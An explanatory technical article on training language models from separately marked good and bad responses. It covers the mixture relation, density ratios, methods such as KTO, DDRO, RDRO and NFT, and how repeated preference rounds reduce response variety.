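# Learning the distribution of preferred responses from separate sets of good and bad examples

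## Marking single responses good or bad

Unpaired preference learning trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on responses that someone has judged one at a time. A model writes responses to prompts, and people, or programs standing in for them, mark each response good or bad without having to compare it with another. A developer then uses the two sets of responses to train a better model.

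The procedure is part of post-training, which turns a model trained on internet text into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which fits it to people's preferences; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Good and bad marks can record someone's judgment for use in preference fine-tuning, or whether an answer to a checkable task is right.

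### A language model as a probability distribution

Ask a language model the same question twice and it may give two different answers. The reason is that the model does not store an answer. For a prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible response y, and each answer is a draw from that distribution. The model builds a response out of tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each one in the light of the prompt and the tokens before it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, accordingly write the probability of a whole response of m tokens as a product:

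$$p(y|x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p(y_j\,|\,x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The sky is" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "blue", then 0.5 to a full stop, then 0.9 to the special token that ends the response. The response "blue." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Without the end token, the product would also include the probability of every longer response that begins with "blue."

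Such a distribution is too large to write out in full. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹ sequences of just ten tokens. It is still practical to sample a response from the model and to compute the probability the model gives to a particular response. That probability is usually tiny. If a response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, its probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. In practice, programmers therefore add the logarithms of the token probabilities and compare the total with another model's total for the same response.

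The other model in that comparison is nearly always the reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The trained model, $p_\theta(y|x)$, usually starts out identical to it; θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The likelihood ratio, $\rho = p_\theta(y|x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. A ratio of 2 means that training has made the response twice as probable.

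To measure how far two whole distributions lie apart, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{y}p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and training shifts the split to 0.9 and 0.1, KL(p_θ‖p_ref) is 0.37 and KL(p_ref‖p_θ) is 0.51. If training instead removes the second response, KL(p_θ‖p_ref) rises only to 0.69, while KL(p_ref‖p_θ) becomes infinite. In general, KL(p‖q) is large when q gives little probability to responses that p produces often, and it is fairly insensitive to responses that p has dropped.

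Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change a model. A developer collects example responses and adjusts θ to make them more probable, by minimising the average of −log p_θ(y|x) over the examples. Lambert shows that if the examples come from a distribution q, this average equals a constant plus KL(q‖p_θ), so lowering it moves the trained model toward q. With enough examples and a flexible enough model, supervised fine-tuning reproduces q, including its faults.

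### Learning from pairs

Most of the methods that made chatbots usable learn from paired data, which consists of two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The labeller picks a response that suggests a polite apology with a new deadline over one that suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

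Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such choices into a score. A second network, the reward model, learns a number r(x,y) for each response, on the assumption that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by comparison:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The labeller picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when it leads by one point and 88% of the time when it leads by two. The developer then trains the language model to maximise its average score minus β·KL(p_θ‖p_ref), where the constant β controls how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The exact optimal solution multiplies each p_ref(y|x) by exp(r(x,y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

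Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Reading the exact solution backwards gives r(x,y) = β log ρ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Inside the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt, and what remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_{\text{better}})-\beta\log\rho(y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

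Both methods rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which real choices need not follow. A labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, cite such cycles as the standard counterexample. The formula also depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Paired data therefore cannot show whether the labeller liked both responses or neither.

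Human preference data is also expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a vendor costs about half a million dollars, with data delivered in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and expects buyers to throw away a good part of the early batches.

### Where single marks come from

Unpaired data consist of single responses, each marked good or bad. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training tool, specifies a format in which each record holds a prompt ("The sky is"), a completion ("blue.") and a label (true). Unlike a pair, which only shows which of two responses is better, the label shows whether a response is good or bad. But it doesn't rank the responses within each group, so a brilliant response and a passable one both get "true".

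The main reason to accept that loss is the supply of data. In *KTO*, an early and influential method for data of this kind, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued that good/bad marks are more abundant than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. They expected the larger volume to make up for the weaker signal. How far it does depends on which of four common sources the marks come from.

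Paid annotators are the most orderly source of these labels. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) builds its theory on the case where the reference model writes the responses and human annotators label each one "preferred" or "unpreferred". Because every response gets one of the two labels, the reference model's distribution is exactly a mixture of the preferred and unpreferred distributions. Labeling takes annotators' time, however, and the labels may not be consistent. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, an August 2026 survey of feedback types, reports that people who give absolute ratings use their scales inconsistently and drift toward the middle, so one annotator may call a response good that another would call bad.

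Users mark responses without being paid. A chatbot can show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response, and its operator can also infer approval from the logs, for instance from what a user types next. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) lists such logs as a source of feedback separate from deliberate annotation. The volume of this feedback is very large, but a user's reaction does not always reflect the quality of the response.

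For some tasks, a program can mark a response right or wrong by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known one, or by running code against a set of tests. The same survey rates these marks as typically low in noise but limited to domains where correctness can be checked externally, which excludes tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

The remaining source is existing data in another form. For datasets with numerical scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest counting responses above a threshold as good and those below it as bad. For datasets of pairs, a developer can split n pairs into 2n single examples, marking the winners good and the losers bad. Hugging Face's tool does this automatically when it receives pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind this split naive. A response can lose a comparison without being bad. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence,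 Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a popular paired dataset built from four scored responses to each prompt, with the top scorer as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser. Splitting those pairs can therefore mark the second-best response as bad, even if it scored only a fraction of a point lower.

In some experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt, which removed the original pairing entirely and shrank the dataset.

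### Two datasets

Two public datasets, both small for the field, show how much the source of the marks matters. Both draw on UltraFeedback, a 2023 collection of responses rated by GPT-4 instead of human judges. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), UltraFeedback contains 255,864 responses from a pool of 17 models, each rated for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

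UF-G (UltraFeedback GPT-3.5-Turbo Helpfulness) contains 6,088 good responses (about 39%) and 9,644 bad ones, with one response per prompt. Higuchi and Suzuki describe it as UltraFeedback filtered by helpfulness and then converted to unpaired form. It is unclear who labelled the responses. Takahashi and colleagues name GPT-3.5-turbo as the labeller, but GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. GPT-3.5-Turbo in the dataset's name more likely refers to the model that wrote the responses. An even split of UltraFeedback among its 17 models would give each about 15,050 responses, close to UF-G's 15,732.

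MIX-14K, or KTO Mix 14K, contains 6,750 good and 6,750 bad responses. Its makers split every pair in DPO-Mix-7K, which samples equally from UltraFeedback, Capybara and Orca, so each prompt appears twice, once with a good response and once with a bad one. Splitting pairs gives an even balance even if all the responses are excellent or all are dreadful, so the balance is no evidence of how often a labeller would approve of a response on its own.

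Takahashi and colleagues suspect that MIX-14K is easier to learn from because its responses are matched. They consider UF-G closer to real conditions, where a developer can seldom get both a good and a bad response to every prompt. That seems right about the prompts, but the case of the paid annotators requires developers to collect fresh responses from the model they are about to train, and they did not do this for either set.

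A developer could run supervised fine-tuning on the 6,088 good responses in UF-G, which would move the model toward whatever distribution they came from but leave the 9,644 bad responses unused. Training could also lower the probability of every bad response. Because probabilities must sum to one, the freed probability would have to go to other responses, and the bad responses alone don't determine which ones. The problem is to decide which distribution a model should learn from the two sets, and how.

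## How labelling splits the reference model in two

The bad responses determine where the freed probability should go if the developer also knows the distribution the responses came from and the share of them that the labeller approved. The paid annotators mark every response, and all the responses come from the reference model. Their marks therefore split the model's distribution into a preferred and an unpreferred distribution, and one equation connects the three distributions.

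### Deriving the mixture relation

For a prompt x, the reference model writes response y with probability p_ref(y|x), and the labeller marks it good with probability a(x,y), the approval probability. If the labeller is a program that checks the final answer to a sum, a is 0 or 1, because the program always gives the same response the same mark. People disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so for them a can also lie between 0 and 1. The approval probability can also represent graded scores. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which uses negative-aware fine-tuning to train models on mathematics problems, treats a score between 0 and 1 as the probability that an answer counts as good.

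The probability that the model writes y and the labeller approves it is the product of p_ref(y|x) and a(x,y). Adding up these products over all responses gives the approval share, the fraction of the model's responses to this prompt that get a good mark:

$$t(x)=\sum_{y}p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,a(x,y)$$

Bayes' rule now gives the distribution of the good responses. It divides the probability that y appears and wins approval by the total probability of approval. For the bad responses, 1 − a takes the place of a, and 1 − t the place of t:

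$$p^+(y|x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,a(x,y)}{t(x)},\qquad p^-(y|x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,(1-a(x,y))}{1-t(x)}$$

Multiply the first equation by t, the second by 1 − t, and add them. Since a and 1 − a sum to one, the approval probability drops out:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)=t(x)\,p^+(y|x)+(1-t(x))\,p^-(y|x)$$

This mixture relation holds exactly for each prompt, whatever the labeller prefers, even if they approve only responses with an even number of words. It requires that the reference model wrote the responses and that the labeller marked all of them. Both marks must also be possible, because otherwise t or 1 − t is zero and one of the two distributions is undefined.

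Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the labeller approves them with probabilities 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05. On average, 1,000 responses would include 500 As, 300 Bs and 200 Cs, of which the labeller would mark 400, 90 and 10 as good. That makes 500 good responses, so t, the fraction marked good, is 0.5. The good responses are 80% A, 18% B and 2% C. The bad responses are the other 100 As, 210 Bs and 190 Cs, or 20% A, 42% B and 38% C.

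A fifth of the bad pile is A, the response this labeller likes best, because the model writes A so often. One bad mark is therefore weak evidence against a response. The useful information is in how the proportions differ between the piles. If the labeller tossed a coin for every mark, both piles would have the reference model's proportions and we could learn nothing from them.

The preferred distribution also depends on which model wrote the responses. If the same labeller judges a model that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the approval share falls to 0.275 and p+ becomes roughly (0.58, 0.33, 0.09). Takahashi and colleagues call p+ the "true human preference", but specify that they mean the distribution defined by an annotator, not a preference that all people share. The example suggests qualifying the phrase further, because p+ describes what one annotator approves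 of among the responses one model tends to write.

### Subtracting one pile from the whole

Given t, any two of the three distributions determine the third:

$$p^-=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}-t\,p^+}{1-t},\qquad p^+=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}-(1-t)\,p^-}{t}$$

So a developer who had lost the good pile could still reconstruct its distribution. The second formula gives (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.8 for A, and 0.18 for B and 0.02 for C, as before. The subtraction raises A from 0.5 to 0.8 because A is rarer among the bad responses than in the model's output as a whole. A procedure that only lowered the probability of everything in the bad pile would push A down a hundred times.

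However, the subtraction is sensitive to small errors when a response is nearly always bad. For C, the calculation is (0.2 − 0.19)/0.5, and the two numbers being subtracted are almost equal. If the developer estimated C's share of the bad pile as 0.41 instead of 0.38, the result would be −0.01, which cannot be a probability.

NFT and direct density ratio optimization (DDRO; Higuchi and Suzuki) both replace p+ in the first formula with the trained model, p_θ. This gives an implied unpreferred distribution, (p_ref − t p_θ)/(1 − t), which both methods fit to the bad responses.

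Because p- cannot be negative, the same formula puts a ceiling on p+:

$$p^+(y|x)\le\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{t(x)}$$

With t = 0.5, selecting the good responses can at most double the probability of any response, so the ceiling for B is 0.6. If a trained model gave B a probability of 0.65, its implied unpreferred distribution would give B a probability of −0.05, so the model could not be the preferred distribution for this reference model and labeller. When the labeller approves of 90% of responses (t = 0.9), no response can become more than 11% more probable, while at t = 0.01 a response can become a hundred times as probable. A response that the reference model never writes has a ceiling of zero, even if the labeller would have approved of it.

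### The density ratio and the relative density ratio

Estimating p+ directly would mean estimating a probability for every possible response, most of them tiny. The methods built on the mixture relation work with ratios of distributions instead. The density ratio g* compares the two piles, and the relative density ratio r* compares the good pile with the reference model:

$$g^*(y|x)=\frac{p^-(y|x)}{p^+(y|x)},\qquad r^*(y|x)=\frac{p^+(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

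A g* of 2 means that the response makes up twice as large a share of the bad pile as of the good one. An r* of 2 means that it is twice as common among the good responses as in the model's output. The relative density ratio is also the likelihood ratio ρ that a trained model would have if it matched the preferred distribution perfectly. For the three responses, the values are:

| Response | p_ref | a | p+ | p- | g* | r* |
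|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 2.33 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 19 | 0.1 |

Dividing the mixture relation by p+ turns it into a relation between the two ratios, 1/r* = t + (1 − t)g*, and therefore

$$g^*=\frac{1/r^*-t}{1-t}$$

For C, that is (10 − 0.5)/0.5 = 19. The original papers define r* differently. Higuchi and Suzuki define it as p_ref divided by p+, the inverse of the ratio in the table, so their r* for C would be 10. Takahashi and colleagues define it the way the table does.

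The approval probability has an even simpler link to r*. Bayes' rule gave p+ = p_ref a/t, so

$$a(x,y)=t(x)\,r^*(y|x)$$

The probability that the labeller approves a particular response is thus t × r*. For A, this is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. Statisticians had the same formula before anyone applied it to language models. *DEDPUL* (2019) deals with data in which some examples are known positives and the rest are unlabelled. It computes the probability that an unlabelled example is positive as the share of positives times the ratio of the positive density to the overall density. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a version of NFT for image generators, also contains this product. It is a coefficient between 0 and 1 that relates the step from the original model toward the good images to the step from the bad images toward the original model.

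Since a cannot exceed 1, r* cannot exceed 1/t, which restates the earlier ceiling. Only a response that the labeller always approves reaches it. The density ratio g* has no such limit. If the labeller approved C with probability 0.005 instead of 0.05, r* for C would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and g* would rise from 19 to about 192. If the labeller never approved C, r* would be zero and g* infinite. This happens whenever a program marks answers right or wrong, because each response always gets the same mark, so g* is infinite for every wrong one.

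Large values of g* cause trouble even when they are finite. The average of g* over the good pile is 1, because the calculation adds up p-. C contributes 0.38 of that 1, although it makes up only 2% of the good pile. An estimate of the average therefore depends heavily on a handful of good Cs. The expected number in a batch of 1,000 responses is 10, but 7 or 13 would not be surprising. Those counts would give estimates for C of about 27 or 15 for g*, and 0.07 or 0.13 for r*. The errors in g* and r* are similar in proportion, but the absolute error in r* is too small to matter much to any average, while the error in g* can swamp the contributions of A and B. Takahashi and colleagues blame large density ratios for the instability of DDRO's training, and built their own method, relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), on r* for that reason.

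Inverting g* does not help, because the ratio p+/p- is infinite for any response that the labeller always approves. r* stays bounded because its denominator is a mixture that contains p+, so the denominator can never be less than t times the numerator. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) introduced this device for comparing two distributions in general, and showed that estimates of the relative ratio converge faster than estimates of the ordinary one. In that setting the statistician has to choose the mixing weight and construct the mixture, whereas here the labelling supplies both, with the reference model as the mixture and the approval share as the weight.

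### One approval share or one for each prompt

Higuchi and Suzuki's paper and Chen and colleagues' paper both appeared in May 2025, and neither cites the other. Their decompositions are identical except for notation. The papers differ mainly in how they treat t.

Chen and colleagues derive the relation from Bayes' rule, as above, and keep a separate approval share for each question. They can do so because their model writes 16 answers to every question and a program marks each one. The fraction marked correct estimates t(x). This estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.125 if the true share is 0.5. They discard questions on which all the answers are right or all are wrong, because the formulas would divide by zero. The filter also removes many questions that the model can sometimes solve. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 answers will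 be wrong.

Higuchi and Suzuki also begin with a share for each prompt, but then assume that a single t applies to all of them. This is attractive for a dataset such as UF-G, which has one response per prompt, because a single good or bad mark gives almost no information about that prompt's approval share. However, it turns the relation from an identity that follows from the rules of probability into an assumption about the data. The assumption is rarely exactly true, since most models do better on easy prompts than on hard ones. Takahashi and colleagues make the same assumption for RDRO and call the constant an approximation.

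Zheng and colleagues get a constant share by construction. Their images come with numerical scores. For each prompt, they subtract the average score from each image's score, divide by a scale factor, cut the result off at −1 and 1, and map it onto the range from 0 to 1. An image of average quality for its prompt gets an approval probability of 0.5, so t is about 0.5 for every prompt unless the cut-off affects many images. The marks therefore lose their absolute meaning, and a prompt whose images are all superb has the same approval share as one whose images are all poor.

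### The approval share and the fraction of good examples

The fraction of good examples in a dataset of labelled responses equals t, apart from sampling error, if the reference model wrote the responses and the collector kept all of them. Collectors often don't keep them all, or use other sources, because they may want equal numbers of good and bad examples, discard one kind to save money, or take the two kinds from different places.

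Suppose the collector in the running example throws away three quarters of the good pile at random. That leaves 125 good responses and 500 bad ones, so the good fraction is 0.2. The approval share is still 0.5, because neither the model nor the labeller has changed. Random thinning leaves the good pile at about 80% A, so p+ and p- are also unchanged, and so is g*. But mixing p+ and p- in the proportions of the dataset no longer reproduces the reference model. It gives A a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, instead of the reference model's 0.5.

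Statisticians who work with positive and unlabelled examples call the two situations the single-training-set scenario, in which all the examples come from one dataset, and the case-control scenario, in which the positive and the unlabelled examples come from two independent datasets (survey in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, 2018). Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, illustrate the second with one database of patients who have a disease and another of the general population. The number of records in each database doesn't reflect how common the disease is. They point out that the true share of positives cannot be estimated from such data, and they complain that researchers often apply methods designed for one scenario to data from the other.

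A known t makes the damage easy to repair. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended corrections for the study of events such as wars, which are so rare that they can make up a tiny part of the data. *17 Rare Events*, a chapter of online statistics notes, explains one of them. If a logistic model learns from a sample with the wrong balance, only its intercept is off, by an amount that depends on the true share and the share in the sample. In terms of the running example, the thinned dataset contains 100 good As and 100 bad ones, so a classifier trained on it would put the approval probability of A at 0.5. The correction multiplies the odds of approval by

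$$\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{1-f}{f}$$

where f is the fraction of good examples in the dataset. With t = 0.5 and f = 0.2 the factor is 4. Even odds become four to one, and the approval probability returns to 0.8. The same factor corrects B and C. Without t, there is nothing to put into the formula.

Takahashi and colleagues set t to the good fraction of each dataset, 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K, and call this choice natural. But their reference models did not write the responses, and MIX-14K is evenly balanced because it was made by splitting pairs. The two values are better understood as settings that cap r* at 2.56 and 2 than as measurements of how often people approve of the reference models' responses. Higuchi and Suzuki give the learning rate and batch size in their training details, but no value for t.

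A developer who still has access to the labeller can measure the average approval share, t, to within about 0.05 by having 400 fresh responses from the reference model marked, each to a different prompt. A developer who has only the two piles and the reference model can sometimes estimate t without new marks, because the mixture relation also holds for averages. If the good responses average 200 words, the bad ones 120 and fresh responses to the same prompts 160, then t must be (160 − 120)/(200 − 120) = 0.5. This works only if the reference model wrote the marked responses and a single t fits all the prompts. If different features of the responses, such as length and vocabulary, give clearly different values of t, at least one of those conditions has failed.

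## What a model gains by matching the preferred distribution

The mixture relation lets a developer recover the preferred distribution, p+, from marked responses, but it gives no reason to want a model that matches p+. To judge p+ as a goal separately from the training method, suppose that training works perfectly and the model ends up equal to p+. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, recommend this separation. A developer who first defines the distribution that describes the desired behaviour and only then looks for a way to approximate it can tell a badly chosen target from a bad approximation.

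### The reference model, given approval

The preferred distribution, p+, is the reference model conditioned on approval. In Bayesian terms, p_ref is the prior, the good mark is the evidence, and the approval probability a(x,y) is the likelihood of that evidence. A developer could sample from p+ without training by drawing responses from the reference model and showing each one to a labeller until one gets a good mark. When t, the approval share, is 0.5, this takes two tries on average. The purpose of training is to produce a model that samples from the same distribution without the labeller.

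In the example with three responses, weighting each approval probability by the response's share of p+ gives the approval rate of a perfectly matched model:

$$0.8\times0.8+0.18\times0.3+0.02\times0.05=0.695$$

Approval rises from 50% to about 70%. It stays well below 100% because the labeller is inconsistent, and would reject about 150 of the 500 responses in the good pile on seeing them again. More than half of the remaining bad marks would fall on A, the labeller's favourite. Since even A gets a bad mark one time in five, no model can get more than 80% approval from this labeller.

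The general formula for the approval rate after a perfect match is

$$\frac{\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,a(x,y)^2}{t}=t+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{t}$$

where Var(a) is the variance of the approval probability across the reference model's responses. Here it is 0.0975, which gives 0.5 + 0.195. A labeller who tosses a coin for every mark has zero variance, so matching p+ gains nothing. At the other extreme, a program that marks answers right or wrong has a² = a, and approval rises to 100% in one step.

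For that second case, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) that p+ is the ideal target. Of all the distributions that give probability only to correct answers, p+ is the closest to the reference model in KL(p‖p_ref). It also preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. If one valid proof is ten times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also ten times as likely under p+.

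### The link to reward maximisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, with its KL penalty, has the exact solution p_ref·exp(r/β), rescaled. If the reward is r = β log a, the exponential is simply a, and the rescaling divides by t:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(\log a(x,y))}{t(x)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,a(x,y)}{t(x)}=p^+(y|x)$$

So p+ is the optimum of a familiar objective whose reward is the logarithm of the approval probability. With β = 1, the rewards for A, B and C are −0.22, −1.20 and −3.00. The logarithm gives very low rewards to responses that the labeller almost never approves, so the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B.

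A developer who used the approval probability itself as the reward would get a different distribution, whatever the value of β. With β at about 0.39, the solution is roughly (0.81, 0.14, 0.05). It has the same 69.5% approval rate as the preferred distribution, but its KL divergence from the reference model is slightly smaller, at 0.221 instead of 0.238. The preferred distribution therefore diverges slightly more from the reference model than its approval rate requires.

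Without the KL term, the best policy is to answer A every time, which gives an approval rate of 80%. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that it would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should produce a range of responses. A model that matches p+ has a somewhat lower approval rate but keeps some of that range.

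How much of the range a trained model keeps also depends on how training approximates the target distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that, for right-or-wrong marks, reinforcement learning with a small β has almost the same target as supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. But reinforcement learning reduces KL(p_θ‖target), which is fairly insensitive to responses the model has dropped, while supervised fine-tuning reduces KL(target‖p_θ), which is sensitive to them. They trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each proof, using a family of divergences between these two. Models trained near the supervised end were best at finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, while those trained near the reinforcement learning end were best at getting a proof right the first time.

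### Repeated rounds

If one round leaves 30% of the responses unapproved, the developer can run another. The new model becomes the reference model, the labeller marks its responses, and the developer trains a model to match the new preferred distribution. Each round multiplies the probabilities by a and rescales them, so after n rounds of exact matching the distribution is proportional to p_ref·aⁿ, where p_ref is the original reference distribution.

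| Rounds | A | B | C | Approval | Chance that two responses differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 69.5% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.078 | 0.001 | 76% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.0001 | 78.5% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 | below 0.0001 | 79.8% | 1% |

The second round adds 6.5 percentage points of approval but the third adds only 2.5, because once the model mostly answers A, little variance is left to exploit. Its answers still become less varied with each round, and by the fifth the model is almost the collapsed policy that reward maximisation without a KL term would have produced.

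*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of this process that already happens by accident. The image generator Midjourney shows a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and the picks end up in public datasets that can train later generators. In the paper's analysis, a user chooses among K candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(r). When K is very large, a round of choosing and retraining multiplies each output's probability by exp(r) and rescales, which is the matching step with exp(r) in place of a. The paper shows that n such rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with β = 1/n. It also proves that the model converges to one that produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the original model.

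How much variety the model loses depends on how responses are scored. If answers are marked only right or wrong, all correct answers tie, and further rounds of perfect training change nothing. But if people approve of one response with probability 0.80 and another with probability 0.79, repeated rounds eventually eliminate the second, even though few people would care about the difference.

Repetition cannot raise the probability of a response above zero if the original model never writes it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) makes the same distinction for models trained on checkable tasks: refreshing the reference model helps when useful answers are rare, but not when they have zero probability.

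One way to preserve variety is to keep mixing data from the original model into training. Ferbach and colleagues analyse retraining in which a fixed share of each round's data comes from a reference distribution, and prove that the average of exp(r) still ends higher than it started. If half the data in the running example came from the original reference model, the process would settle near (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). C would keep half its original probability, but approval would be only 62%, less than after a single full match. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in repeated preference training. Without an anchor to the original model, the trained model can collapse onto one response. With an anchor, every response keeps some probability, but if the anchor is weak, the model can still come close to collapse.

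### Cyclic preferences and the case against DPO

The argument for p+ in Higuchi and Suzuki starts from a weakness in direct preference optimization (DPO): its Bradley-Terry formula cannot reproduce cyclic preferences. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with the same probability q, which is not one half. If scores could produce these choices, they would satisfy

$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\sigma(r_B-r_C)=\sigma(r_C-r_A)=q$$

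Since σ always increases, the three differences must be equal. They also add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Each difference is therefore zero, so q = σ(0) = 1/2, which contradicts the assumption.

If the labeller compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal by symmetry, so DPO leaves the reference model unchanged even if q is 0.9. Collecting more comparisons does not help. Higuchi and Suzuki conclude that DPO lacks statistical consistency, since more data need not bring the model closer to what people prefer. They propose instead to learn p+ from responses marked individually as good or bad, which requires no formula for how people choose.

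The proof is correct, but it is a weak argument for p+, because single marks do not record cycles either. If the labeller in the proof approves each of the three responses half the time, p+ equals p_ref, so a method that converges to p+ would also leave the model unchanged. Any approval probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 are compatible with a score for each response. For an approval probability a, setting r = log(a/(1 − a)) gives a = σ(r), and the scores in the running example are 1.39, −0.85 and −2.94. Unpaired data avoid the contradiction because they do not include the comparisons between responses that would reveal it.

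Takahashi and colleagues make a related criticism of SPIN, a method that starts from single example responses and compares them with the model's own. They conclude that SPIN cannot represent cyclic preferences because its final loss is the same as DPO's. The same limit applies to p+ and every other distribution over responses, because a distribution gives each response one number and so cannot rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

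### What statistical consistency guarantees

Whether a method is consistent depends on the target. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, treat an annotator as someone with an implicit preference distribution, p\*, who picks y₁ over y₂ with probability p\*(y₁)/(p\*(y₁) + p\*(y₂)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log p\* as the score. They prove that under this assumption the optimum of DPO is

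$$p_\theta(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$$

If p\* is proportional to the approval probability a, then DPO with β = 1 converges to exactly p+. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it converges to the result of ten rounds of matching, which in the running example is more than 99.99% A. DPO is consistent for such annotators, but its target depends on β. The advantage of p+ is that its definition doesn't depend on any assumption about how people make comparisons. This is a narrower advantage than the cyclic proof suggests.

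The preferred distribution depends on the rest of the labelling setup, including the labeller, the instructions and the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, and the same labeller marks its responses. The preferred distribution is then about (0.22, 0.12, 0.66). Approval rises from 7% to 25%, but even a consistent method would produce a model that most often answers C, which the labeller rejects 95% of the time.

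Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, use a different notion, rank-order consistency, meaning that training preserves the order of the responses from best to worst. They assume that a single utility function determines this order, which rules out cycles. Even then, the trained model's probabilities follow the order only if the penalty for leaving the reference model is small enough. The preferred distribution in the last example does not follow the order, since C has the highest probability. Only the relative density ratio, r* = p+/p_ref, always ranks responses correctly, because it is proportional to a.

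Supervised fine-tuning on the good responses alone is also consistent for p+, since a flexible enough model converges to the distribution its examples come from. This method is much simpler and needs no bad responses or value for t, so consistency is no reason to prefer a method based on density ratios. Using the bad responses is justified only if they make the estimate more accurate when data are limited or the model is imperfect, which has to be shown with error bounds and experiments.

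### When the labellers disagree

So far we have assumed a single labeller, but most datasets combine the judgments of many people. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies of language models in which annotators comparing pairs of responses agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, where random choices would agree 50% of the time.

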